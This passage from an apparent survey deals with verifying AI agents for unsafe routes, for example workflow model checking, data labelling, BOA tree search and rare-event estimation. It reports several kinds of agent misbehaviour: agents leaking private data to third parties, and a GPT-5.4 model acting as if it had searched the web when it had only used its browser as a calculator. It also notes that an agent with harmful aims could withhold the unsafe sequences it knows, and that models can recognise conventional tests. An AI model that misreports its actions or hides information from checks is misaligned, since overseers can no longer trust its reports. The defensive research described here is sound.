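This makes the unsafe outcome depend on the request. Sending the full record would be fine if the user had asked for it, so a map has to include the user's request among its facts. Deciding what belongs in *N* also takes judgement, and AgentRaft uses a vote among three language models to do this. In a test against human judgements, the vote flagged 98% of the pieces of data an agent shouldn't have sent, and 97% of its flags were correct.

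AgentRaft draws a graph of the agent's tools, with an edge wherever one tool's output could supply data that another needs. It first discards pairs whose data types don't fit, then uses a language model to check the rest. Next it finds every loop-free chain from a tool that retrieves private data to one that sends data to somebody else. For each chain, a language model writes five realistic requests that should lead the agent along it.

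Lin, Wu and colleagues built four test agents with 474 such chains. AgentRaft reported excessive sharing on 319 of them, and human reviewers confirmed 295 (62% of all the chains). The researchers then ran the same chains on five existing agents (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenClaw and Hermes). The agent followed the intended chain in 2,337 tests and revealed too much in 759 of those (32%).

All of these agents ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the results don't describe products such as Claude Code with the models they normally use. Claude Code shared too much in 12% of the runs that followed the intended chain, compared with 34% for Codex. Because the agents had the same model and tools, most of the difference must come from the software around the model, for instance how much of a file it passes on. Knowing an agent's model and tools is therefore not enough to tell how likely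 it is to take a route. The rates in ordinary use could be quite different, because AgentRaft generated the requests to lead the agents along particular chains.

Chen and Cong (2025), in *AgentGuard*, asked the agent to list unsafe ways of using its own tools, then to run them as a test. An early prototype, tried on Aider, confirmed some unsafe sequences of tool use but also proposed sequences with tools that Aider didn't have. This approach relies on the agent to reveal the unsafe sequences it knows about. That may be reasonable for a careless agent, but an agent with a harmful aim of its own would have a reason to leave some out.

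Developers can also create unsafe routes by mistake. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a program that checks the fixed workflows developers write for their agents. It found 36 previously unknown bugs in open-source projects, and the maintainers have fixed 33 of them.

### How many routes the graphs miss

Nobody has a complete list of the routes open to a real agent, so researchers can't tell what share of them these projects found. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how many vulnerabilities remain in their five main agents. Lin, Wu and colleagues say they didn't measure how many unsafe chains AgentRaft missed because users can phrase requests in endless ways and the agent may respond differently each time.

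There are some partial measurements, though, which compare a tool's findings with a list from another source:

| Tool | List used for comparison | On the list | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLens | published vulnerabilities in OpenClaw | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| AgentRaft | connections between tools that human reviewers identified | 720 | 653 | 67 |
| SCAN-MCP | multi-tool vulnerabilities confirmed when its filters were off | 27 | 19 | 8 |
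| SCAN-MCP | single-tool vulnerabilities confirmed with another scanner, AI-Infra-Guard | 70 | 27 | 43 |

The OpenClaw vulnerabilities were already public, so they may have been in the training data of the language model inside AgentLens. This probably explains little of the result, because the same model without AgentLens found two of them in each of two attempts and none in a third. But the test covered only vulnerabilities that people had already found, and those that nobody has found may be harder for AgentLens too.

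AgentRaft found about 91% of the connections between tools, but a route with three connections appears in the graph only if all three were found. If AgentRaft missed connections at random, the graph would include about 0.91³ = 75% of such routes. But it typically missed connections that the tools' descriptions didn't make clear, so a poorly documented tool could be missing from many routes at once.

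Zha and colleagues compared SCAN-MCP with AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, on the same 100 servers. They confirmed 105 single-tool vulnerabilities with SCAN-MCP and 70 with AI-Infra-Guard, but both scanners found only 27 of them. An operator who relied on SCAN-MCP alone would have missed 43 real vulnerabilities that AI-Infra-Guard found.

Some of SCAN-MCP's omissions come from its filters, which remove reports with too little evidence so that analysts don't waste time on false alarms. When Zha and colleagues switched the filters off, the number of multi-tool reports on the 100 servers rose from 20 to 96, and the number they could confirm rose from 19 to 27. Analysts would have had to check 76 more reports to find eight more real vulnerabilities. A developer looking for bugs to fix might reasonably keep the filters on, but an operator who wants to claim that no route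 remains would have to switch them off and check all 96 reports.

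## Can every route through an agent's workflow be checked?

Showing that no unsafe route remains is easier if the agent can't choose the order of its steps. Many developers fix that order in a *workflow graph*. Its nodes are steps, such as calling a language model, using a tool or asking a person, and its edges show which step may follow which. The graph is finite and exists before the agent runs, so a program can check a rule about the order of steps on every path, usually in less than a second. The check doesn't cover what the model writes at each step, and it doesn't work for an agent that makes its own plan.

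### Turning a rule into an automaton

Suppose the office assistant follows a fixed workflow. It reads the file, looks up the address, writes a draft and asks a person to approve it. The assistant sends the draft if the person approves it, or goes back to drafting if they want changes. To save people's time, the developer also lets the assistant skip the approval step for short messages.

The office has a rule that the assistant must not send anything before a person has approved. A program can turn this rule into an *automaton*, a simple machine that moves between a few states as events happen:

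| Current state | After "approve" | After "send" | After any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| not approved | approved | rule broken | not approved |
| approved | approved | approved | approved |
| rule broken | rule broken | rule broken | rule broken |

The program then combines the automaton with the workflow by pairing each step with a state of the automaton. Six steps and three states give 18 conceivable pairs. Starting from "read, not approved", the program adds every pair that can come next and stops when it finds nothing new. It reaches seven pairs:

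| Step just taken | State of the automaton | Steps that may follow |
|---|---|---|
| read | not approved | look up |
| look up | not approved | draft |
| draft | not approved | ask, send |
| ask | not approved | draft, approve |
| approve | approved | send |
| send | approved | none |
| send | rule broken | none |

The last pair breaks the rule. Tracing back from it gives the path read, look up, draft, send, which uses the shortcut for short messages. If the developer removes the shortcut, six pairs remain and none breaks the rule. The person can ask for changes any number of times, so the workflow has infinitely many paths, but they pass through only these six pairs, so a finite search can cover them all. Sheyner's later attack-graph program combined a network with a rule in much the same way.

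Suppose the developer adds a step after approval in which the model polishes the wording. The workflow still passes the check, although the assistant can send text that nobody has approved. To catch this, the automaton has to return to "not approved" whenever the assistant drafts or polishes. The search then finds the path read, look up, draft, ask, approve, polish, send. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* reports this kind of bug in an open-source project whose workflow returned its final revision without passing it to the reviewer.

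### What Agentproof found

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads workflow graphs directly from LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK, four popular frameworks for building agents, so developers don't have to describe their workflows again in a model checker's language. The tool checks the shape of the graph and can also combine the graph with automata.

A simpler test checks whether a person always sees a message before the assistant sends it. The program deletes every human step from the graph and looks for a path that still reaches the sending tool. In the office assistant's first workflow, the shortcut provides such a path, and removing the shortcut leaves none. But the workflow with the polishing step would pass this test, because every path to sending still goes through a person.

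Agentproof's rule language is less suited to this job because it has no direct way to forbid an action until another has happened. One of its seven rule forms requires that if *a* happens, *b* must follow before *a* happens again. The paper's example for software releases requires approval to follow deployment, so a workflow that deployed first and asked for approval afterwards would satisfy it. A workflow that deployed once and never asked for approval would also pass, because the automaton for this form registers a violation only when *a* happens a second time. The deletion test is a better choice for an operator who needs approval to come first.

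Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows, which they wrote themselves:

| Problem | Workflows affected |
|---|---|
| Structural defect, such as a step that leads nowhere | 5 of 18 (just over a quarter) |
| No human approval step | 10 of 18 (just over half) |

They deliberately included typical mistakes, so these shares don't indicate how common the problems are in practice. They also accept that some of the ten workflows may carry too little risk to need a human step. Structural defects often don't lead to an unsafe outcome. In one workflow, the developer had forgotten to connect a draft to the sending step, so some emails would never go out. In another, a group of brainstorming agents took turns forever. Neither fault leads to a leak. A missing approval step is more likely to open a route to an unsafe outcome.

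The tests also included 15 rules and ten randomly simulated runs of each workflow. The graph search found the violations that appeared in the simulated runs, plus one that did not. In that case, one path through the workflow skipped the human review of a drafted email, and none of the ten runs took that path.

Agentproof's structural checks took about a tenth of a second on artificial graphs of 5,000 nodes. The largest search that combined a workflow with an automaton had only 24 pairs of a workflow step and an automaton state. Larger searches should also be fast, since 5,000 steps and a three-state automaton give at most 15,000 pairs. State explosion isn't a problem because the workflow graph leaves out facts about files and permissions.

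### What the graph leaves out

Some of Agentproof's omissions cause false alarms. It treats every edge as one the agent can follow, even if the conditions for following it can never be met. Xavier and colleagues haven't measured how often this happens.

The tool can also miss routes for other reasons. In LangGraph workflows, it recognises human steps by looking for words such as "human" in their names, so it could mistake a step called "humanise text" for one done by a person. In its formal model, only tool steps have tools, so if the language model that writes the draft could also send email by itself, the graph wouldn't show it. If the software adds agents or changes edges during a run, the earlier result no longer applies.

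The shape of a graph reveals only some mistakes. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* examined 783 workflow bugs reported by users of 13 frameworks, and about three-quarters of them could not be seen from the shape alone. For example, two steps that run at the same time may save their results in the same place, so that one overwrites the other. The graph looks normal, but there is a mistake in how the software merges the results.

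The paper's program, Apsis, adds such details to the graph. On 135 workflows with known bugs, it detected 84% of the bugs, compared with 50% when it used only structural checks. It raised false alarms on 8% of the repaired versions. Three language models given the same workflows to review detected between 77% and 88% of the bugs, but they flagged between 49% and 67% of the repaired versions.

Apsis checks a workflow for twelve kinds of mistake, so a clean result means only that it found none of them. It can't replace a search for paths that break the office's own rule. The two methods work well together because Apsis checks how the software merges results, which most developers would never think to write a rule about.

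### Following private data

A workflow graph can show that the assistant sends a message, but not whether the message contains anything private. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labelling data. Its example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar and can list events, change them and send emails. When a medical appointment clashes with a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. This discloses private information even though no attacker is involved and each tool works as intended.

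To find suitable rules, the researchers start with the people affected and what they could lose. The user could lose privacy, and colleagues could miss a change to a meeting. This leads to two rules:

- An email must not contain details that are private from its recipient.
- After every change to an event, the agent must email everyone attending.

An automaton can check the second rule because it concerns the order of steps. Checking the first requires a label on each piece of information, and anything derived from that information must carry the same label. For example, if the agent summarises a private appointment, the summary must be labelled private too.

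Doshi and colleagues described the agent's steps, tools and messages in Alloy, a language for modelling software designs. Each message has labels for its confidentiality and how far the agent can trust it. Alloy's analysis program searches every sequence of steps up to a chosen size for one that leaks private data. It quickly found leaks when the agent had no restrictions. When the researchers added rules that block private data or require the user's confirmation, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and tell the people attending.

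The search is *bounded*, meaning it checks only sequences up to a set number of steps, so it doesn't prove that longer ones are safe. Suppose the calendar drops the privacy label whenever the agent saves something in it. The agent could then copy the title of the medical appointment into the notes of a work meeting and later email the notes to colleagues. A search that stopped before the email step would miss this leak. The paper gives neither the limit used nor an argument that longer sequences are safe.

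The result also depends on correct labels. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring every tool to supply them, but a tool could label private data as public by mistake. They checked only a design and had not yet built the separate program that would inspect each tool call and enforce the rules.

### Long tasks and agents that plan as they go

Agentproof is one of 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review by Dantas and colleagues. They found that existing verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions. None of the studies showed model checking on tasks that may need hundreds of actions, such as fixing bugs in large software projects.

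This doesn't contradict Agentproof's figure of 5,000 nodes. A developer draws a workflow in advance and usually gives each step only a few possible successors. An agent that plans for itself may be able to follow any action with any other, and its choice depends on what it has just read. But the review overstates the evidence when it gives 5,000 nodes as the size reached by Agentproof's combined search, because Xavier and colleagues timed only the structural checks at that size.

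Several agents working at once are even harder to check. According to the review, combining them into one system makes the checking problem PSPACE-complete, like the general planning problem. If the agents can't see one another's state, some questions about what they could jointly bring about are undecidable, meaning no program can answer them in every case. Both multi-agent studies in the review avoided this difficulty by treating the whole system as a single process.

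Checks before a run also need a finite workflow fixed in advance. Dantas and colleagues say most deployed agents don't have one, because they choose each action after seeing the result of the last. For such agents, they recommend checking each action just before it happens. The same kind of automaton can do this by following the agent's actions during the run. It can stop a message that nobody has approved, but it can't rule out an unsafe outcome later in the run. A blocked agent may also try another route.

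The review gives no figures for how many agents plan as they go. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 16 of the 20 deployed systems it studied in detail used predefined workflows. In its wider survey, 68% of deployed agents took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene. These figures are a year old, and developers may have given their agents more freedom since. Even a predefined workflow can leave many decisions to the agent. One of the systems always looked up a customer's insurance cover, reviewed the medical need and identified risks, in that order, but the agent decided how to complete each part. Checking the order of the three parts wouldn't reveal what the agent might do within them.

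Dantas and colleagues also graded the evidence for nine main claims in this field on a scale from medical research. Seven received the lowest grade, "Very Low", which means that larger studies would probably produce substantially different figures. One of the seven, the claim that checking workflow graphs finds structural defects in under a second, received this grade because it rests only on Agentproof's 18 workflows. The grade applies to the measurements and doesn't cast doubt on the underlying mathematics, since a search that visits every pair covers every path in the graph.

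One person selected the review's studies. When three of the authors repeated the search in September 2026, they found 11 relevant studies that the review had left out and agreed that three of the 38 it included didn't fit its criteria. Its finding that nobody has verified very long tasks may therefore not hold beyond the studies it covers.

### Restricting the agent to what can be checked

Designers can restrict an agent that has too much freedom to be checked. Doshi and colleagues argue for narrow agents that do one job, accepting "reduced autonomy and utility" in return for stronger guarantees. For the office assistant, that could mean building the approved workflow into the software and giving the model no other access to the mail tool. The assistant would then be less helpful. For example, if a client was away, it couldn't find out who was covering and write to that person instead, unless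 the developer had included those steps.

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, measured the cost of one strict check. In their system, a language model writes a complete plan before using any tool. A program then checks the labels on all the data in the plan, and the agent can't change the plan afterwards. They compared the share of tasks completed with and without the label check:

| Tasks | Without the check | With the check |
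|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for agents with tools | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| A version with several linked requests | 62.5% | 35.3% |

The agent lost nearly half of its successes when the check was added. Most of the loss came from a rule that information from untrusted sources must not influence important actions. The rule stops an attacker who plants a false bank account number in an invoice, but it also blocks payment of an honest invoice, because that account number comes from outside too. Both columns of the table use a fixed plan, so the table doesn't show how much the plan itself reduces the agent's usefulness.

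*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that avoided this trade-off in its tests. A language model also writes a plan for each task, but it can build the plan from smaller ones that have already passed the checks. In one example, an airline's agent may cancel a booking only if it was made within the last 24 hours and the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. The model's plan checked the time of booking but not whether any flights had already been taken. The verification program considered every branch of the plan, found one that cancelled the booking without the second check, and rejected the plan before the agent had used any tools.

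The model then gets a description of the fault and a limited number of attempts to repair the plan. He and colleagues tested the system on 207 tasks with four language models. The agents broke none of the written rules and completed on average 1.7 times as many tasks as they did with the best competing methods. SPA instead ends the task when a plan fails, because its designers don't want a model to keep revising an unsafe plan until it passes. Soteria's rules are also tailored to each business and people check them by hand, while SPA applies the same general restrictions on data everywhere. These differences probably explain much of the gap in usefulness, although the two systems were tested on different tasks.

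Soteria can't always verify the whole plan. If the repairs fail, the agent uses the best partly verified plan, and it may also depart from a plan that passed. A separate monitor therefore checks every tool call and blocks any that would break a rule, so the perfect record in the tests can't be credited to the plans alone. Soteria writes and checks each full plan only after a user makes a request, so before deployment an operator can verify the smaller plans but not the combinations the model will make from them.

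## Can the agent's own likely behaviour be searched instead?

A map of every route the environment permits includes many that a given agent would never take. Several research groups instead search only the routes a particular model is likely to take, which removes most of these false alarms. However, the results apply only to that model with its current settings and instructions, so an operator who changes any of these has to repeat the search.

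### Asking the model for an action in each state

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, describe the environment as a Markov decision process, the kind of model Jha and colleagues used for networks. A language model now makes the choices instead of an intruder:

1. The program describes the starting state to the model in ordinary English and asks it for an action.
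2. It adds the states this action can lead to, with their probabilities, and ignores every other action.
3. It does the same for each new state until there are none left.
4. A model checker calculates the exact probability of reaching an unsafe state.

They tried this with five small models on three simple tasks:

| Task | Unsafe outcome | Reachable states | Probability of the unsafe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
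| Drive a taxi to a fuel station | running out of fuel | 6 to 11 | 0 for two models, 1 for three |
| Cross a slippery frozen lake of 16 squares | falling into the water | 4 to 17 | 0 for one model, 0.96 to 0.98 for four |
| Buy and sell a stock | bankruptcy | 48 to 691 | 0 for three models, 0.15 for one |

The fifth model had not finished the stock task after five hours. It also took more than four hours on the lake task, probably because it reasons at length before each answer.

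The model that never fell into the water could reach only four squares, too few to cross the lake, so it could not do its task. The numbers match an agent that always tries to move up from the top row, where the edge blocks it, so it only slides from side to side.

"Memoryless" means the model's choice depends only on the current state. This excludes nearly all agents, because they take account of earlier messages, tool results or failed attempts. An analyst could add the agent's history to the state, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

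Gross and colleagues also fixed the random seeds, so that the model always gave the same answer to the same question. If the office assistant behaved like this, it would follow a single path, because nothing in its environment happens by chance, and one test run would be enough to check it. Real agents are less consistent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 runs of coding agents, in which success rates varied from one run to the next even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most probable token.

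Few people have tried to calculate such probabilities for realistic agents. Of the 38 studies reviewed in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, only *ProbGuard* (2025) addresses probabilistic safety. It treats the agent and its environment as one system that moves between states partly by chance, and uses this model to predict violations while the agent runs.

### BOA's tree of possible runs

Lin and colleagues found their unsafe trajectories with a program called BOA, which allows for both randomness and memory. BOA starts from the user's request and builds a tree of different texts the model might write. When one of these texts contains a tool call, BOA runs the tool, adds the response to the tree, and branches again from there. Each path through the tree is a trajectory, made up of the model's output and the environment's responses.

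Following every branch is impossible, so BOA drops the least probable ones. A fixed limit wouldn't work, because a trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This makes every long trajectory extremely improbable, including perfectly typical ones. BOA's threshold therefore depends on the number of tokens, *n*:

τ(*n*) = ε · *L*ₙ

Here *L*ₙ is the average probability of the first *n* tokens in trajectories at least *n* tokens long, and ε is a small number the analyst chooses. If ε is 0.01, BOA considers trajectories at least a hundredth as probable as a typical one of the same length.

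Let *T* be the set of trajectories that reach the threshold, and *P*(*r*) the probability of trajectory *r*. The *safety score* is

*S* = Σ *P*(*r*) over the safe trajectories in *T* ÷ Σ *P*(*r*) over all trajectories in *T*.

Suppose the office assistant has only four possible trajectories, all of the same length:

| Trajectory | Probability | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user what to do | 0.70 | yes |
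| Write the draft and stop | 0.24 | yes |
| Email the text to an outside address | 0.05 | no |
| Post the text on a public web page | 0.01 | no |

The assistant leaks the text in 6% of its runs. To find *L*ₙ, we weight each probability by how often its trajectory occurs, which gives 0.70² + 0.24² + 0.05² + 0.01² ≈ 0.55. The score then depends on ε:

| ε | Threshold | Trajectories counted | Safety score |
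|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.055 | 2 | 0.94 / 0.94 = 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.0275 | 3 | 0.94 / 0.99 ≈ 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.0055 | 4 | 0.94 / 1 = 0.94 |

With ε at 0.1, the assistant gets a perfect score because both leaks fall below the threshold. A smaller ε solves the problem here, but it may not help if the assistant can leak the text in many ways. Suppose it could word the outside email in 100 equally likely ways. Each version would have a probability of 0.0005, so even with ε at 0.01, BOA would ignore them all. The score would rise from 0.94 to 0.99, although the assistant would leak the text just as often.

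### What BOA found and what it cost

Lin and colleagues took their prompts from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of tasks on which agents may act unsafely. They ran four models once on each task with greedy decoding, then selected 72 prompts, some on which all four models had been safe, some on which all four had been unsafe, and some with mixed results. They also say they chose six prompts from each of eight categories, which would make 48, so part of this description must be wrong. BOA had up to 600 seconds for each prompt.

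All four models produced unsafe trajectories on prompts that had looked safe. The models differed more clearly on the mixed prompts, where the average score was 0.55 for Qwen2.5 32B and 0.18 for Llama-3.1 8B.

BOA can also compare defences. On seven prompt-injection tasks, Llama-3.1 8B scored 0.40 without a defence. Adding instructions about which text to trust raised its score to 0.83, while a more general safety reminder lowered it to 0.33. Qwen2.5 32B scored 1.00 with either defence.

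The average cost per prompt was modest:

| Model | Tokens generated | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 92,900 | 358 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6,700 | 122 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12,800 | 139 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1,100 | 190 |

The smallest model needed the most tokens because it kept making invalid tool calls and trying again.

### How much of the tree BOA covers

A score of 1.00 in these experiments does not prove that a model has no unsafe trajectory above the threshold. Lin and colleagues say that BOA could prove this with enough computing time, but their searches were much more limited. BOA extended the text four tokens at a time and tried at most ten continuations at each point. At the end of each turn, it continued from only a sample of the texts it had found. For most of the models, the search used as many tokens as 10 to 20 ordinary runs.

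The experiments also define the score slightly differently, as the fraction of explored trajectories that were safe. BOA deliberately follows branches that look dangerous, so if every trajectory counts equally, this fraction could make a model look less safe than it is. Any unsafe trajectories in branches BOA never reaches would have the opposite effect. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often one will fail.

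BOA assumes that a tool always gives the same response to the same call. In a real office, the mail server might be down, or a colleague might change a file before the assistant reads it again. BOA would follow only one of these possibilities. It also relies on a language model to judge whether a trajectory is safe, so it can miss a real leak if the model wrongly judges the trajectory safe. Flagging a safe trajectory as unsafe matters less, because a person can read the reported trajectory and reject it.

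All four models are far weaker than today's agents, which also work on much longer tasks. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a typical coding agent run can now involve hundreds of tool calls. The tree can branch after each call, so we can infer little from BOA's short searches about how much of such a run BOA could cover.

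### Keeping count of the branches left out

A search can be more informative if it records how much probability it has skipped. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, present LLMChecker, a program that does this for short texts. At each step, it keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen fraction α or it has *k* tokens. It assigns the remaining probability to a separate "rest" state.

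Even a very short text produces a large tree. With α at 0.8 and *k* at 15, five tokens from the model Mistral-7B produced a tree of about 260,000 states, which took more than 13 hours to build and check.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) show in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* that if the tokens kept at every step have at least a fraction α of the probability at that step, a tree *L* tokens deep covers at least α^*L* of the total probability. For α = 0.8 and five tokens, this is only 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. Their own trees use α = 0.99 and eight tokens, which would guarantee 0.92 coverage. But they keep at most two tokens at each step, so the guarantee fails whenever the two most probable tokens together have less than 99% of the probability.

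Kapoor and colleagues count the remaining probability as unknown. If a tree contained harmful texts with a total probability of 2% and left 8% unknown, the true figure would be between 2% and 10%, provided the judge made no mistakes. BOA's score gives no such range, because it divides by the probability of the trajectories above the threshold and ignores everything else. The drawback of the tree search is that eight tokens are only about six English words, which is too short for most tool calls.

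### Estimating very rare behaviour

Repeated test runs can give an upper limit on the failure rate without any tree. If an agent fails with probability *p*, the chance that it completes *N* independent runs without failing is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is below 5% when *p* is greater than about 3/*N*. So if we see no failures in 1,000 runs, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. To show that it is below one in ten million, we would need 30 million runs without a failure.

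Related methods are beginning to appear for agents. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) uses 1,000 trials to put an upper limit on how often an agent chooses a suitable tool, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies limits on the chance that an agent completes a multi-step task. These limits apply only to the conditions in the trials. For example, testing an agent on 1,000 harmless requests reveals little about how it responds to an attack.

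A small number of runs can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests in a single greedy run, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

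To avoid generating so many answers, they used *importance sampling*. They altered the model so that it misbehaved more often, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for the change. Let *P*(*r*) be the probability of an answer *r* from the original model and *Q*(*r*) its probability from the altered one. The estimate from *N* answers is

(1/*N*) · Σ *P*(*r*)/*Q*(*r*) over the harmful answers.

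Suppose the altered model gives 200 harmful answers in 1,000, and each is 2,000 times as probable as in the original model. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is 200/1,000 × 1/2,000, or one in 10,000.

This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, but it requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for many leading models. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers, not on agents. They found that rewording a request without changing its meaning could make a harmful answer hundreds or thousands of times more likely, so an accurate estimate for one request may be badly wrong for another that means the same thing.

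Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion by training the altered model to produce the rare event. They discuss agents that delete databases, but in most of their tests the event was the appearance of a particular word or word fragment in a text of up to 50 tokens. They chose such events because they could calculate the true probabilities independently. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of estimates were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

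Importance sampling can also miss a route. Suppose the altered office assistant nearly always leaks the text by email, while the original would sometimes post it on a web page. The sample may contain no web posts, in which case the estimate would be too low and the sampled answers would give no sign of the error. Yang and colleagues accept that their checks on the samples can't rule out this kind of error.

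Two other methods look for risky requests. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often requests would make a model consume excessive resources, without using the model's weights. It covers ten open models and two leading ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from the requests most likely to produce bad behaviour, including power-seeking actions, to make forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

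### Forecasts from real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used real requests to forecast how often new models would misbehave. They took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next response. After the release, they compared the forecast with what happened. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5-series models.

Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst one for GPT-5.4 was for how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues found that most of their largest errors came from differences between the test system and the real one, so better engineering may reduce them.

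The method also makes it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested. When GPT-5.2 classified completed runs, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools can change the systems they act on, and testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model imitate the tools, with access to a copy of the code and records of earlier tool responses. A third model then tried to tell real coding runs from simulated ones and did barely better than chance. That result shows the simulations look realistic, but it is weaker evidence that they can forecast how often an agent will cause harm.

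Simulation is still likely to miss very rare failures. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of not producing it.

### What each method can certify

The methods differ in what an operator can conclude from a good result:

| Method | Scale tested | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking with fixed answers | up to 691 states | an exact probability for a memoryless model in the described environment |
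| LLMChecker's token tree | five tokens, about 260,000 states | an exact probability for the branches kept, with the rest unknown |
| BOA | 72 prompts, four models | the search found few or no unsafe trajectories, but others may exist |
| *N* runs without a failure | depends on the budget | a failure rate below about 3/*N* under the same conditions, with 95% confidence |
| Importance sampling | events as rare as one in a billion, in short texts | an estimate that may be far too low |
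| Simulated deployment | about 1.3 million conversations | a forecast for behaviour common enough to appear in the sample |

None of these methods can yet show that a realistic agent will almost never fail. Suppose an office uses its assistant 10,000 times a year and will accept one leak per century on average. The assistant's failure rate must then be no more than one in a million. To support that rate with testing alone, the office would need about three million test runs without a leak, as many tasks as the assistant would handle in 300 years.

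## Can a real environment be described well enough to search?

A program can prove that an agent has no route to an unsafe outcome without running the agent millions of times, but the proof covers only the description the program searches. People can describe a small system with a few narrow tools quite well. To describe an office full of files, passwords and colleagues, they have to make assumptions, and one wrong assumption can hide a route. Language models have become much better at writing formal descriptions and at finding facts that people overlooked, but they can still leave something out.

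### What a description has to include

The office assistant's original description had four facts. A description of a real deployment needs at least the following:

| What to describe | Example for the office assistant | What a program can collect | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and their side effects | creating a meeting also emails everyone invited | each tool's name and inputs | effects that the manual omits |
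| Permissions | it may read the shared folder | access settings | whether a setting is deliberate |
| Credentials | a settings file contains a password | text that looks like a password | what else the password might open |
| Network reach | it can contact the mail server | firewall rules, results of connection tests | where outside services send the data next |
| Stored data | the confidential file contains a customer's address | file names, text that matches a pattern | what is confidential, and from whom |
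| People and other agents | a colleague forwards whatever the assistant sends | records of past messages | what they might do next time |

Scanning programs have supplied attack-graph tools with network facts for over twenty years. They record settings well but are much worse at working out the consequences, so a person has to fill in the last column.

A mistake in one row can make the search miss a route even when another row is accurate. Suppose the office denies the assistant access to the payroll folder, but the assistant can read a settings file that contains an administrator's password. A search that uses only the list of permissions finds no route to the payroll, even though the list is accurate. To find the route, the search needs a description that records that reading the file gives the assistant the password, and that includes everything the password opens.

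People are the hardest part to describe. Harp and colleagues' planner chose everyone's actions, but only from a written list. If an analyst assumes that any message to a colleague may end up anywhere, the assistant can't email anyone in the office without causing an alarm. The analyst could instead assume that colleagues follow the office's rules, but should state this assumption because any proof of safety would then depend on it.

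### Tools with no finite list of actions

A classical planner needs a finite set of actions, but an agent with a command line can type anything. The 95 characters on a standard keyboard can form about 3.6 × 10³⁹ different lines of just 20 characters. Most of these aren't valid commands, but nobody has a list of the ones that are, and a command can also start a program that the agent has just written. In a web browser, an agent can type any text into a form, and clicking a button may open a menu on one site and confirm a payment on another. The site's owner can also change what the button does.

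Safety engineers have the same problem with household robots. In their usual method, hazard analysis and risk assessment, they start with a fixed list of a machine's functions and work out what could go wrong with each. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARGOS* that a robot that follows open-ended instructions has no such list. Their program instead looks for dangerous combinations of up to three risk factors, and it expanded 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazard scenarios. For a robot carrying hot soup near a child, it found that an emergency stop to avoid a collision could spill the soup and scald the child. This is a good way to find dangers that a fixed list would miss, but it can't show that no others exist.

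Analysts can make the set of actions finite by grouping them. Wang and colleagues counted each command in a security tool's manual as one action, which gave them 1,800 actions, linked by more than 900 kinds of fact. An earlier planner they describe had only about 30. Some researchers use much broader groups, such as a single action for gaining higher privileges, and leave out how an attacker would do it.

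Grouping actions hides the differences within each group. Suppose the office assistant has a command line, and the analyst sorts its commands into those that read files, those that change files and those that send data outside. The analyst puts the backup command in the second group because it creates files, but those files are on another company's server. If the office then blocks every command in the third group, the search finds no route, even though the assistant can still copy the confidential file to the other company by running a backup.

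In a monotonic model, the analyst can avoid this by giving each group of commands every fact that any of them could make true, and only the preconditions they all share. Changing a file would then count as a possible way to send text outside, so the search would report a leak whenever the assistant could edit a document containing confidential text.

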